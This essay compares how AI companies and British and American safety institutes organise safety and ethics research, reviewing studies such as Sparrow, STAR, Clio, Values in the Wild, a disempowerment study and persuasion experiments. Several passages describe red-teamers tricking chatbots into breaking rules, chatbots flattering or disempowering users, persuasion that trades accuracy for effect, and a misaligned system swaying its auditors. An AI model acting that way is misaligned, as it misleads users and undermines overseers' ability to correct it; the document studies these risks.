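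Societal Impacts has a harder time influencing a release, because much of its evidence comes from people using Claude. Before a model is public, the team can only study its predecessors. It can still affect the next model if colleagues turn its findings into tests. In February 2026, for example, the team published a study of when and why workers let AI agents complete tasks without supervision. An alignment researcher could use the results to design a test that leaves Claude unsupervised for as long as real users typically do. This would be fairly deep collaboration, with Societal Impacts supplying the realistic situation and the alignment researcher measuring what the model does in it.

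The leadership also has to bring together evidence from different parts of the company. Expansión reports that Jared Kaplan, another co-founder and the chief science officer, has responsibilities in technical research, model evaluation and risk reduction. Clark oversees the Frontier Red Team and Societal Impacts. If Alignment is part of Kaplan's area, as seems likely, alignment researchers and social researchers share no boss below the top of the company. Clark's side would also have to pass the Frontier Red Team's results to Kaplan's before anyone could judge a model as a whole.

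Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, can evidently delay both training and release. On 30 November 2026, he announced that the company had postponed the first stage of training its next frontier model from November to January. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company wanted time to protect its model weights (the numbers that determine how a model works) and to improve alignment. Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the decision. He also disclosed that the company had postponed some launches because its safeguards might not prevent misuse, according to Entrepreneur's *Anthropic CEO Says the Company Is Holding Back New AI Models*. Anthropic also plans to try waiting 14 days before it uses its newest models to develop more powerful ones.

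These delays show that safety concerns can hold up a product with a lot of money behind it, but not that the head of Alignment or Safeguards could have stopped a launch if Amodei had disagreed. The published reasons were misuse, security and alignment, and Mathur and Entrepreneur mention no delay over fairness or social effects. A company could have excellent safety and ethics researchers and still delay a launch only for dangerous capabilities, leaving biased answers to be fixed afterwards.

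Anthropic said in the same announcement that it had already moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, mainly from the teams that train and run its models, and was now moving more than 100 others. Alignment researchers will presumably have more daily contact with model builders as a result, but the moves won't bring them closer to Societal Impacts.

Employees who disagree with a release have some ways to object. Anthropic has an emergency system for incidents of harmful use, a general forum for suggesting safety improvements, and an anonymous channel for reporting possible violations of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing severe risks from its models. If Ana believed managers had skipped a test required by the policy, she could use the anonymous channel. Joseph's finding about dialect would probably not count as a violation,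 so he would have to raise it in the general forum or with his manager. Confidentiality protections apply, but the anonymous channel is for breaches of a policy mostly about the dangers safety researchers study.

The board above the chief executive is elected in an unusual way. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed before selling shares to the public, the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the directors. Its trustees have no financial stake in the company and are meant to have expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. A company belonging to the co-founders holds 50.1% of the votes on most other shareholder matters, including the election of the remaining directors. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must also by law weigh shareholders' interests against those of people affected by its conduct.

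Both communities could in principle appeal to that duty. A board could delay a model because it might help somebody build a weapon or because it treats some users badly, but the trustees' influence on any one release is indirect. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the documents as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the Trust, and regards the Trust as a good governance body but not an AI safety body. The listed areas of expertise do include safety but not AI ethics by name, though public policy and social enterprise could cover parts of it.

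### OpenAI puts safety under research

OpenAI moved its safety teams under research. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff in July 2026 that the teams would report to Mia Glaese in the new role of vice-president of research and safety. Stan (2026) reports this in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, citing Wired. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, was leaving, and Saachi Jain took over temporarily. Heidecke had overseen both alignment and tests for dangerous capabilities, which Anthropic puts in separate parts of its organisation. According to Stan, this was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had put its safety organisation under a research lead.

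One sensible reason for safety researchers to work closely with the people training a model is that they can get fixes into it, while researchers in a distant department may only be able to recommend them. The technical work also overlaps. Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, point out that training models on human feedback began as a safety technique and also made chatbots more useful. They see no clear boundary between safety research and research on making systems more capable.

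An executive responsible for both safety and ethics research may favour the safety research that also improves the product. Delaney and colleagues looked at 80 safety papers that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published between January 2022 and July 2024. The largest share, 39%, was about better use of human feedback. The researchers found little or no work on the risks of many AI systems interacting, and did not expect companies' incentive to do it to grow much. The data are old and do not show whether a particular reporting line caused the pattern. But the incentive exists, and it would affect ethics research too. A research chief has a commercial reason to support work on reducing offensive answers, because it protects the company's reputation, but no such reason to support a study that recommends keeping a chatbot out of schools.

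The July merger does not by itself bring OpenAI's safety staff any closer to the company's ethics researchers. Stan's report covers alignment, evaluations and research, but not who manages the people who study fairness or social effects.

A review body can still bring different kinds of evidence together. Under rules OpenAI published in April 2025, an internal Safety Advisory Group assesses whether protections against severe risks are good enough and makes a recommendation, which the company's leadership can accept or reject. The topics the group covers matter as much as who sits on it. The 2025 rules covered biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI systems that improve themselves, but moved political persuasion, which is closer to many ethics researchers' interests, to other company policies.

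### Review councils and mixed red teams

Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory, has relied more openly on central councils. In 2025, it described a Responsibility and Safety Council, co-chaired by its chief operating officer and its head of responsibility, which reviewed projects against Google's AI principles. A second council, led by co-founder Shane Legg, focused on the risks of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks. It recommended safety measures and worked with the first council. According to Google's 2025 documentation for some Gemini models, the Responsibility and Safety Council reviewed ethics and safety assessments and made release decisions.

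A council like this can hear from both kinds of researcher without putting them in the same team. If a filter that blocks dangerous chemistry questions also blocks ordinary questions from people who write in dialect, the council's members can see both results and decide what to do. Unless the council asked Ana and Joseph to test the filter together, though, they could each submit a report and never meet, which would be close to compartmentalized coexistence.

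Microsoft has combined safety and ethics work at a lower level of the organisation. Its Office of Responsible AI, founded in 2019, sets rules for the whole company and reviews sensitive uses of AI. Its AI red team began in 2018 with conventional security problems and later took on responsible AI harms. By January 2025, the team had tested more than 100 generative AI products, looking both for ways to steal data and for harmful content such as stereotyped images. It is a mixed team in a loose sense, although most of these problems concern systems already in use, and security specialists are not necessarily worried about losing control of AI. Microsoft Research also has a Sociotechnical Alignment Center, which studies how to measure the harms of AI systems properly.

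In November 2023, Meta broke up its separate responsible AI team and moved most of its members into groups working on generative AI. The company's 2025 framework for catastrophic risks covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. Ethics specialists who work among product engineers may be able to change a product quickly, but they may also have few colleagues who share their training and less contact with the people who assess catastrophic risks.

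The descriptions of Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta date from 2023 to 2025, so they are weaker evidence about late 2026 than those of the recent changes at Anthropic and OpenAI. For each company, the table gives the closest degree of sharing that the known arrangement supports.

| Company | Arrangement | Degree of sharing | Not public or unclear |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic (2026) | One institute over the Frontier Red Team, Societal Impacts and Economic Research; Alignment not among the merged teams | Reporting line for the Frontier Red Team and Societal Impacts; employer for Alignment and Societal Impacts | Whether any team can stop a release without the chief executive's agreement |
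| OpenAI (2026) | Safety teams under a vice-president of research and safety | Employer | Where researchers on fairness and social effects report |
| Google DeepMind (2025) | Central review council, with a second council for the risks of general AI | Employer, with a common review of releases | How the councils settle disagreements, and whether the arrangement has changed |
| Microsoft (2025) | Central responsible AI office; red team that tests for both security flaws and social harms | Mixed team, at least by remit | How many red team members come from each community |
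| Meta (2023–2025) | Responsible AI staff spread among generative AI groups; separate framework for catastrophic risks | Employer | Whether the two kinds of staff review releases together |

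## What research do company teams that mix the two produce?

Researchers at Google DeepMind and Anthropic have published several studies that draw on both AI safety and AI ethics. They have tested whether a chatbot insults particular groups, catalogued the values that Claude expresses, and estimated how often it encourages beliefs or decisions that users may regret. Author lists and contribution notes suggest that outside collaborators and a few people already interested in both fields contributed at least as much to this work as company teams that designed a study together.

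### A test for joint design

A paper with authors from both communities can still be two separate pieces of work under one title. Suppose Ana builds a filter that stops Calder's chatbot from explaining how to make poison, and Joseph adds a table showing how often it blocks harmless questions from people who write in dialect. They have divided the labour, and Ana would still have a complete paper without the table. If Joseph's results led them to change their definition of a successful filter, and Ana had to retrain the filter to meet it, that would be joint design, because neither could then remove their part without ruining the paper.

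A paper counts as mixed work if its central question or measurement depends on both fields and people from both fields helped shape it. Readers can judge the first condition from the paper itself. For the second, they need a contribution note, which lists who designed the experiments and who only wrote code or commented on a draft. Authors write these notes themselves and don't state which field each contributor comes from, so readers have to infer that from earlier publications.

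A researcher interested in both safety and ethics can also write a thoroughly mixed paper alone, but such a paper is little evidence that sharing a workplace made a difference.

### Three layers of evaluation

Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues (2023), in *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*, argued that developers can't show that a system is safe by testing the model alone. They took the idea from safety engineering. Engineers used to check a machine part by part, but later learned that accidents also arise from how parts, software and operators interact.

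A framework developed at Google DeepMind has three layers. *Capability* covers the technical system, including its outputs and the data that went into it. *Human interaction* covers what happens to the people who use it. *Systemic impact* covers its effects on society, the economy and the natural environment. Evaluators can work on all three at once.

To evaluate misinformation at the capability layer, an evaluator could ask a chatbot thousands of questions about an election and count the false answers. At the human interaction layer, she would test whether people believe those answers, which may depend on who they are and whether the chatbot clearly labels its output. For example, one chatbot might get 4% of its answers wrong but link to the election office, so that only one in ten users believes a false answer. Another might get 2% wrong but sound certain, so that six in ten users believe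 a false answer. Per 100,000 answers, the less accurate chatbot would mislead 400 people and the more accurate one 1,200.

At the systemic impact layer, the evaluator would study whether the false answers spread and whether they damage trust in shared sources of information. A country with respected fact-checkers may suffer little from errors that would do serious harm elsewhere.

The framework also applies to dangers that worry safety researchers. Weidinger and colleagues suggest testing whether a model produces hazardous biological information, how easily a person could use it, and how a resulting biohazard might spread. The framework depends on both fields because it brings ethics researchers' usual questions about users and institutions into a safety test.

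The researchers also reviewed the evaluations they knew of that had been applied to generative AI by October 2023. Most tested only capability. Several kinds of harm had few or no evaluations, including threats to human autonomy and damage to jobs or the environment. About 75% of the evaluations covered text, four covered audio, and none covered video. Even popular subjects had gaps. Of 83 evaluations of how models represent groups of people, 60 covered only text, and 14 looked at links between occupations and gender, treating gender as either male or female.

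All 13 authors worked at Google DeepMind. Five of them (Stevie Bergman, Lisa Anne Hendricks, Maribeth Rauh, Iason Gabriel and William Isaac) also published a paper that year on representation in AI evaluations at FAccT, an ethics conference. Gabriel, a philosopher, had written about alignment in 2020. The framework therefore looks more like the work of ethics researchers who took an interest in safety testing and broadened it than a collaboration between equal numbers of safety and ethics researchers.

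Developers have since taken up parts of this approach. Weidinger and colleagues listed monitoring of real use among the methods for the human interaction layer, and Anthropic now does this on a large scale, though it may not have got the idea from Google DeepMind. No major developer appears to require tests at all three layers before release. Tests at the systemic layer would be the hardest to require, because many effects on society appear only after release and because Weidinger and colleagues thought governments and other outsiders were often best placed to measure them.

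They also wanted to separate the people who build a system from those who run the tests meant to assure the public, because developers tend to optimise for any test they can see. OpenAI's merger of safety and research in July 2026 does roughly the opposite.

### Sparrow and STAR

DeepMind had tried a more practical combination a year before the framework. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022), by Amelia Glaese and colleagues, describes Sparrow, a research chatbot trained to follow 23 rules, such as not making threats and not pretending to be human. The researchers asked people which answers they preferred, as in ordinary training on human feedback, and also whether an answer broke a particular rule. Participants who tried to trick the trained chatbot into breaking a rule succeeded about 8% of the time.

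Sparrow comes close to being designed jointly by the two fields. It was trained on human feedback, an alignment technique, to follow rules, many of which concerned harms that ethics researchers study. Its authors included the alignment researcher Geoffrey Irving as well as Weidinger, Rauh, Gabriel and Isaac. Another author, Glaese, also known as Mia, took over OpenAI's safety teams in 2026.

Two other members of the Sparrow project, Laura Weidinger and John Mellor, later led *STAR* (2024), a red-teaming study. In it, 225 people held 8,360 conversations with a company's chatbot and tried to make it break its content rules. Each person received a randomly generated assignment that specified the rule to break, how hard to push and what kind of user to imitate. For hate speech and stereotypes, the assignment also named a target group by race, gender or both.

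The raters usually belonged to the group under attack. Two of them scored each conversation on a four-point scale and explained their scores. If the scores differed by two or more points, a third person read both explanations and gave another score.

To test whether this matching mattered, the researchers also collected ratings from outsiders. Members of the target group judged that the chatbot had broken the hate speech rule in 50% of cases, compared with 41% for outsiders. For stereotypes, the figures were 44% and 41%, a difference that could easily be chance. The combined result is unreliable because the researchers give the outsiders' overall rate as 30% in the text and 39% in a table, and neither can be the average of 41% and 41%.

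Members of the target group were not significantly better or worse than outsiders at attacking the chatbot, but membership did seem to affect what people counted as a failure. Members more often objected to indirect references and "positive" stereotypes, while outsiders more often objected when the chatbot failed to challenge a user's offensive remark. A company that trains a model on such ratings will therefore get a somewhat different model depending on who the raters are.

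STAR also shows how much researchers' instructions influence what red-teamers find. The researchers compared samples of almost 4,000 conversations from STAR and from an earlier Anthropic project with more open-ended instructions. About 25% of the STAR sample was grouped under gender and race bias, compared with 4% of Anthropic's. Requests for help with malicious acts made up 1% of the STAR sample and 21% of Anthropic's. This difference is expected, because the STAR team had asked for attacks on social groups, but it means that a company can red-team its models without learning much about discrimination.

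STAR's method depends on both fields because it combines adversarial testing with the idea that lived experience is a kind of expertise. But its subject is mostly ethics, and the author list doesn't show whether anyone from a safety team helped design it. Interest in red-teaming has continued outside Google. For example, *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues, 2026) treats red-teaming as a form of data work, though this doesn't mean that companies have adopted STAR.

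### Clio and the values that Claude expresses

Anthropic's mixed research relies heavily on Clio, a tool for finding patterns in conversations without having staff read them. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) explain how it works in *Clio*. A language model summarises each conversation, leaving out private details. Clio groups similar conversations, discards groups that come from too few accounts, and has a model describe each remaining group. Another model then removes any group whose description still contains private information.

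In a test on 19,476 artificial conversations, Clio reconstructed the categories with 94% accuracy, compared with 5% for random guessing. An audit of 5,000 real conversations found no private information in the final groups. *CLIOPATRA* (2026) has since challenged this kind of protection by trying to extract private information from the summaries.

The Clio paper mainly divides the labour between two parts, each of which could have been its own paper. In one, the researchers described what people did with Claude in a million conversations. In the other, they reported how Anthropic's Trust and Safety staff used Clio to find misuse, such as a network of automated accounts that produced spam for search engines. For that purpose, Anthropic turned off some of the privacy protections and allowed authorised staff to trace results to individual accounts.

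Anthropic combined safety and ethics concerns more closely when it used Clio to check its own misuse filters. The filters had wrongly flagged requests for help with CVs and for Dungeons & Dragons combat statistics, but had often missed sexual content when a user asked for a translation. Safety staff tend to worry about what a filter misses, while ethics researchers also want to know which innocent people it blocks, and Clio let Anthropic examine both in one analysis. The paper's 21 authors, all from Anthropic, include Jack Clark and Jared Kaplan, who now have responsibilities in different parts of the company's research, so the tool evidently had support from more than one team.

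Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025), in *Values in the Wild*, built on Clio to identify the values Claude expresses. They sampled 700,000 conversations from one week in February 2025 and kept the 308,210 in which Claude's answers depended more on judgement than on facts. A language model then named the values in each conversation. For instance, if a user complained about a job and Claude suggested reshaping the role, the model might record "personal agency".

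The researchers found 3,307 different values. Helpfulness and professionalism each appeared in about 23% of the conversations, and transparency in 17%. Claude strongly resisted the user's values in 3%, usually when someone wanted harmful or unethical content. Human reviewers approved 98.8% of the extracted values they checked. But Claude was evaluating its own behavior, and the researchers acknowledge that a model trained to be helpful may identify helpfulness too readily.

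Alignment researchers can use the results to check whether training produced the intended behaviour, and ethics researchers can use them to examine which values Claude brings to a conversation about somebody's marriage. The researchers also noticed that some rare, undesirable values were signs of possible jailbreaks, and passed these cases to Anthropic's safety teams.

According to the contribution note, Saffron Huang led the project, developed its main ideas, and designed and ran experiments. Esin Durmus contributed to the design, Miles McCain provided engineering support, and Deep Ganguli gave guidance throughout. Huang had already worked in both fields. She co-wrote a 2022 paper on using language models to red-team other language models, and in 2024 she published a paper at FAccT on aligning a model with input from the public. The study does mix the two fields, but much of that mixing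 may have happened before she joined Anthropic.

### Disempowerment

The most thoroughly mixed of these studies is *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, January 2026), which investigated whether Claude disempowers its users. The researchers define people as disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions conflict with their values. They could seldom tell from a conversation transcript what a person really values, so they mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. For example, Claude might confirm a delusion, tell a user that her partner is a narcissist, or write every message a user sends in a courtship.

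The researchers used Clio to analyze 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. A small model removed irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a more capable model rated the potential for disempowerment in the rest from "none" to "severe". About 0.076% of conversations, or 1 in 1,300, had severe potential to distort a user's view of reality. At 100 million conversations a day, that rate would mean 76,000 such conversations daily. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for some kind of disempowerment, compared with less than 1% of those about software development.

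Signs of actual harm were rarer. Users appeared to have adopted a distorted belief in 0.048% of conversations and to have acted against their own values in 0.018%, for instance by sending a message Claude had written and then regretting it. These figures may be underestimates, because people who regret a message don't always tell the chatbot.

The model's ratings are approximate. Over 95% were within one level of a human's, but that is a lenient standard on a four-level scale. The researchers also looked at single conversations, so they could not follow a user over time. Randomised trials, which the British government's AI institute has used to study emotional reliance, are better suited to measuring how chatbots affect people.

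Sharma and colleagues also examined a separate set of conversations that users had rated. Those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received a larger share of thumbs-up ratings than average, so training models on people's preferences might make these personal harms worse.

To test this, the researchers generated up to 32 answers to each of 360 difficult prompts and let a preference model, which predicts what people will like, pick the best. The answers it picked were disempowering about as often as those picked without it.

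The study depends on both fields. Its evidence is about people a product may be harming now, and its training experiment is alignment work. The researchers also link their definition to "gradual disempowerment", the argument that humanity could lose control of its institutions as AI takes over more and more work. On Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's scale, the paper would probably earn the top grade for integration, which is rare in both fields.

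The contribution note gives less reason to credit the workplace. Mrinank Sharma led the project, designed and ran all the experimental analysis, and wrote most of the paper. McCain helped with technical implementation and gave feedback. The supervisors, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, came from outside Anthropic, and both had co-written the 2025 paper on gradual disempowerment. The clearest collaboration on the ideas was thus between an Anthropic researcher and outside academics. The study appeared two months before Anthropic created its Institute, so the new reporting line can't have produced it.

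### What separate teams publish

Company research still usually addresses either safety or ethics rather than both. Anthropic's research site lists 51 posts by its Alignment team and 25 by its Societal Impacts team. One recent Societal Impacts project asked nearly 81,000 users what they wanted and feared from AI. Delaney and colleagues counted companies' safety papers and found that human feedback was the most common topic.

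Two earlier Anthropic studies are closer comparisons for the disempowerment paper. In 2023, Sharma led a study of sycophancy, the tendency of models to tell people what they want to hear instead of the truth. In 2025, McCain led a study of people who turn to Claude for support, advice and companionship, which focused mainly on emotional wellbeing. The 2026 disempowerment paper covers both a flaw in training and its possible effects on users' lives. One would expect such a change if colleagues influenced each other's research, although Duvenaud had also co-authored the sycophancy paper.

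### Other explanations

Anthropic would have wanted something like Clio even without ethics researchers, because it needs to know who is abusing Claude and false alarms annoy customers. Clio is also cheap, at an estimated $48.81 for 100,000 conversations. Google has a similar reason to find out whether its chatbots insult people. The disempowerment study is harder to explain by product needs, because users tended to like the conversations that worried the researchers. A company that cared only about satisfied customers would have had little reason to look for this problem and even less reason to publish what it found.

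Regulation probably encouraged some of the work. In the STAR paper, Weidinger and colleagues note that regulators increasingly request or require red-teaming. But a general requirement to red-team a model doesn't oblige anyone to recruit raters from the groups under attack, so somebody must have thought that those raters' judgement mattered.

These researchers may already have had mixed interests, which is harder to rule out. Huang had published in both fields before the values study, Gabriel had written about alignment before the framework, and Durmus had co-authored Sharma's 2023 paper on sycophancy. If companies hire people like this, they will get mixed papers even if nobody learns anything from a colleague. The projects also share researchers, with Weidinger on all three from Google DeepMind and McCain on all three from Anthropic, so they are not six independent pieces of evidence.

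The employer's clearest contribution was access to data. Sharma searched 1.5 million private conversations for disempowerment, using a tool that colleagues had built partly to study society and partly to catch spammers. Outsiders could have defined disempowerment, and two of them helped to do so, but they could not have searched those conversations.

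## What happened to societal-impact work in government AI safety institutes?

The British government founded its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 to study, among other things, discrimination, persuasion and AI's psychological effects. In February 2025, the government renamed it the AI Security Institute and announced that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The institute still runs large experiments on how chatbots influence people, but it no longer lists discrimination among the social risks it studies. In the United States, officials removed fairness from their requests to their own institute's research partners.

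### The British institute's original remit

The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) listed four areas for early tests: capabilities that criminals or weapon-makers could misuse, societal impacts, the security of AI systems, and loss of control. Societal impacts included psychological effects, privacy, manipulation, democracy, biased outputs and systemic discrimination. The institute was therefore meant to employ both safety and ethics researchers from the start. Unlike the EU AI Office, it is not a regulator, so it can test a company's model before release but can't block the release.

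The institute did run some tests of the kind Joseph would want. Researchers at the AI Safety Institute (2024) wrote profiles of fictional teenagers and asked a language model to act as a friend and recommend careers. When a teenager who liked French and history had affluent parents, the model recommended becoming a diplomat 93% of the time and a historian 4% of the time. When the parents were less affluent, it recommended diplomat 13% of the time and historian 74%. The researchers also repeated an earlier study of image generators and found that newer models produced better images but still showed the stereotypes. They prepared these tests as demonstrations for a summit, not as robust research, and the career figures come from a single example.

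Even then, the institute was moving towards other subjects. In the same document, published a year before it changed its name, the institute announced a particular focus on "psychological and epistemic impacts", meaning effects on how people feel and what they believe.

The choice of staff fits that shift, as the institute lost a senior recruit from AI ethics and gave its social research to an expert on how people think and decide. *Third progress report* (Hogarth, 2024) announced two new research directors: Geoffrey Irving, the alignment researcher who had worked on DeepMind's Sparrow chatbot, and Chris Summerfield, an Oxford cognitive neuroscientist who would lead the work on societal impacts. Hogarth, the institute's chair, had announced Rumman Chowdhury, who had run Twitter's machine learning ethics team, as a research director the previous October. He now said that she would collaborate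 in other ways, partly so that she could continue her other projects.

### The change of name

Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, announced the new name on 14 February 2025. According to the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the institute would focus on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. It would also have a new criminal misuse team, run jointly with the Home Office.

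Kyle said in the press release that the institute's work "won't change". Ten days later, in *AI Security Institute*, Kyle (2025) told Parliament that the new name reflected the priorities the team had "always focussed on". This is wrong about the founding remit, in which the government had listed biased outputs and systemic discrimination, but closer to the truth about the institute's work by then. The AI Security Institute's *Updates on AISI's work*, a list of its posts, shows that in May 2024 the institute reported tests of cyber, chemical, biological and agent capabilities and of safeguards. It had already largely stopped publishing work on bias when Kyle formally ended that work.

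Kyle (2025) argued for the narrower mandate in a letter to the chair of the Commons science committee. He wrote that AI capabilities relevant to national security had clearly risen over the previous 18 months and that the public expected such an institute to study the most serious risks. His department would deal with bias separately, through the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports ways to reduce discrimination, and its work on AI assurance, which checks that organisations adopt AI safely. He included in the institute's mandate both misuse by people and the possibility that AI models themselves could become a danger.

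Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches AI's effects on society, was "deeply concerned" by the exclusion of bias, The Independent reported in *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*. He said the government had previously committed to tackling a range of harms through the AI Safety Institute and it was unclear whether it still had a plan for them. UKAuthority's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute* includes what appears to be a fuller version of the same statement, in which he accepted that national security was an essential duty but said the need to understand AI's effects on inequality, jobs and the environment remained.

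Kyle is right that an institute has to choose, and that it can leave discrimination to others. Britain already has equality law and a regulator to enforce it. But his alternatives are poor substitutes for tests of the most advanced models. The Fairness Innovation Challenge offered up to £400,000 when it opened in 2023, while the institute receives £66 million a year, according to the AI Security Institute's *About* page. The institute also gets access to leading models before their release, whereas a university team with a fairness grant can usually test them only afterwards.

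### What the social teams study now

The AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda*, from May 2025, divides the institute's social research between two teams. Human Influence studies how AI persuades, deceives and forms relationships with people. Societal Resilience, which was new that year, was to track how people and organisations use AI and what large-scale risks result. The institute's *Navigating the uncharted* lists the second team's initial priorities as over-reliance on AI for critical decisions, emotional dependence, fraud and crime, and instability in the financial system.

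By June 2026, the institute was advertising for a team once again called Societal Impacts. The AI Security Institute's *Research Engineer*, a job advertisement, listed the team's risk areas as crime, damage to trust in information, harm to psychological wellbeing, and malicious social engineering (manipulating people into giving away money, passwords or access). This is probably the Societal Resilience team under a new name, because a December 2025 advertisement, the AI Security Institute's *Research Scientist, Open Source Technical Safeguards*, described that team in similar terms.

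| Social topic in the 2023 remit | Position by June 2026 |
| --- | --- |
| Manipulation and persuasion | Kept, under Human Influence |
| Psychological impacts | Kept: Human Influence studies relationships with chatbots, and Societal Impacts studies wellbeing |
| Democracy and trust in institutions | Kept in part, as political persuasion and trust in information |
| Privacy harms | Not among the teams' main topics, though the 2025 agenda included a test of whether AI can trick people into revealing personal information |
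| Biased outputs and systemic discrimination | Outside the stated focus since February 2025 |

A determined researcher could still study inequality at the institute. Societal Resilience planned to study which groups are most at risk from AI and was interested in its use in education, healthcare and justice, where biased decisions do a lot of damage. But no one at the institute has a published responsibility to look for biased decisions.

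Social research is also a small part of what the institute tells the public. None of its posts between mid-June and mid-November 2026 was mainly about social effects. Most were about cyberattacks, biology, and the testing and oversight of AI agents. The posts are an imperfect guide to the institute's research, though, because they leave out its biggest persuasion result of the year.

### Can chatbots out-argue experts?

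*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared chatbots with people who are unusually good at persuasion. Five of the eight researchers were affiliated with the institute. Across four experiments, 6,923 people held 18,978 text conversations. In the main experiments, participants rated their agreement with a policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted with an AI model or a person who tried to persuade them, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted about something non-political.

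The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They chose the policy issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation, and could win bonuses of up to £1,000. They moved opinion 8.3 points more than the control chat did, and AI moved it 4.6 points more than they did. Coaching the debaters with the AI that had beaten them produced no statistically significant improvement.

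AI seems to have won by saying more. Its messages averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers held a model to roughly human length and speed, it only tied with the coached debaters and made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. Across the 13 groups in the analysis, the number of claims predicted persuasion very well, better than the number of accurate claims did. That comparison is only a correlation, but participants were also poor at noticing which persuaders gave them false information.

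In the last experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Professional fundraisers raised 6.6 pence more per person than the control chat, and AI raised 21.3 pence more. About four and a half months later, neither AI nor the fundraisers had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate. The effects in the opinion experiments also faded. After five to ten months, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. One conversation evidently does not change most people for long, though a chatbot that somebody uses every day has many more chances to persuade them.

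An earlier study led by Hackenburg, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), examined what makes a chatbot persuasive and tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 people across 707 political issues. Training a model specifically to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive, and better instructions made it up to 27% more persuasive. Tailoring arguments to the individual mattered much less. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

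### Do people come to rely on a friendly chatbot?

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) followed people for a month. They used a "steering vector" to make five versions of one model, ranging from cold and formal to warm and eager for a relationship. A steering vector is a pattern that researchers add to a model's internal activity to strengthen a trait, or subtract to weaken it.

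They randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to one of these versions and had them talk to it for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They also randomly assigned participants to discuss either personal matters or politics. Another 1,506 people had a single conversation and answered questions a month later.

In the first conversation, participants rated the warmer models 11 points more engaging than the colder ones on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Yet people who used the warmer models were 6 points sadder when conversations ended and relied on the AI slightly more, by 2.7 points. Their emotional and social health was no better. Discussing personal matters instead of politics increased reliance by 8.6 points and left people in marginally worse emotional health.

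About 23% of participants became more attached to the AI while liking it less, which Kirk and colleagues regard as a sign of developing dependency. They estimate that a warmer model produces one additional case for every 23 users. This is far from a diagnosis of addiction. The classification relies on small individual trends over four weeks, and sadness increased mainly in the last week, when participants were about to lose daily access to the model. The evidence that the warmer models brought no benefit is stronger, because it comes from random assignment and standard health questionnaires.

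### Why these subjects lasted and discrimination did not

Safety and ethics researchers can both use these studies without agreeing about extinction. Ana would worry that an AI system could talk its supervisors out of correcting it, and Hackenburg and colleagues discuss the possibility of a misaligned system swaying its auditors. Joseph would worry about voters who believe false claims and about rich campaigns that can afford the best persuader. Both need to know how much a conversation changes somebody's mind. That question belongs to the human interaction layer of Google DeepMind's three-layer framework.

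The reliance study has a similar appeal. Steering vectors come from interpretability research, which is usually counted as safety work, and the harm being studied could affect people who use chatbots now. Kirk and colleagues also argue that the findings matter for alignment, because developers who train models on what people like in a single conversation will overestimate how much people like a warm chatbot after a month.

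Discrimination fits the institute's own criteria less well. In its 2025 agenda, the institute prioritised risks that could cause severe and widespread harm or threaten national security, that the most advanced AI makes worse, and that a government research body is well placed to address. A hiring system can be biased without using advanced AI, and many universities can test one. But these criteria do not rule out discrimination. If millions of teenagers ask the same chatbot about careers and it steers the poorer ones towards lower-paid work, the harm is widespread, and only a body with early access could find it before release.

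Politics probably made more difference than the criteria. Kyle told Parliament that the institute's work did not centre on "deciding what counts as bias and discrimination", and his department's press release mentioned bias alongside freedom of speech. A minister can publish a result about fraud without much controversy, but if a government body announces that a chatbot is biased, people will argue over its definition of bias and accuse it of policing opinions. The timing may also matter, because the government had declined to sign a pact on open, inclusive and ethical AI at a summit in Paris that same week. Computing's *UK's AI Safety Institute drops 'safety'* interpreted both decisions as a turn towards the American approach of putting innovation first, though this is the journalist's inference and ministers did not say it.

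### The United States

The American AI Safety Institute began within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which already treated fairness as part of its work on AI. NIST's 2023 framework for AI risks lists managing harmful bias among the features of trustworthy AI. The institute's first leaders included Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who helped develop training on human feedback, and Rob Reich, a political philosopher from Stanford. Judging by these backgrounds, the institute combined the two communities as well as any government had.

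Housing societal-impact work alongside safety work did not protect it. In March 2025, two months after Donald Trump returned to office, Wired reported that NIST had sent the institute's research partners a new cooperation agreement. In the previous version, NIST had encouraged partners to help identify and fix discriminatory model behaviour related to gender, race, age or wealth. In the new one, it dropped "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills expected of partners and asked them to prioritise reducing "ideological bias". The new wording does not prove that any project stopped, but partners can tell from it what kind of proposal is welcome.

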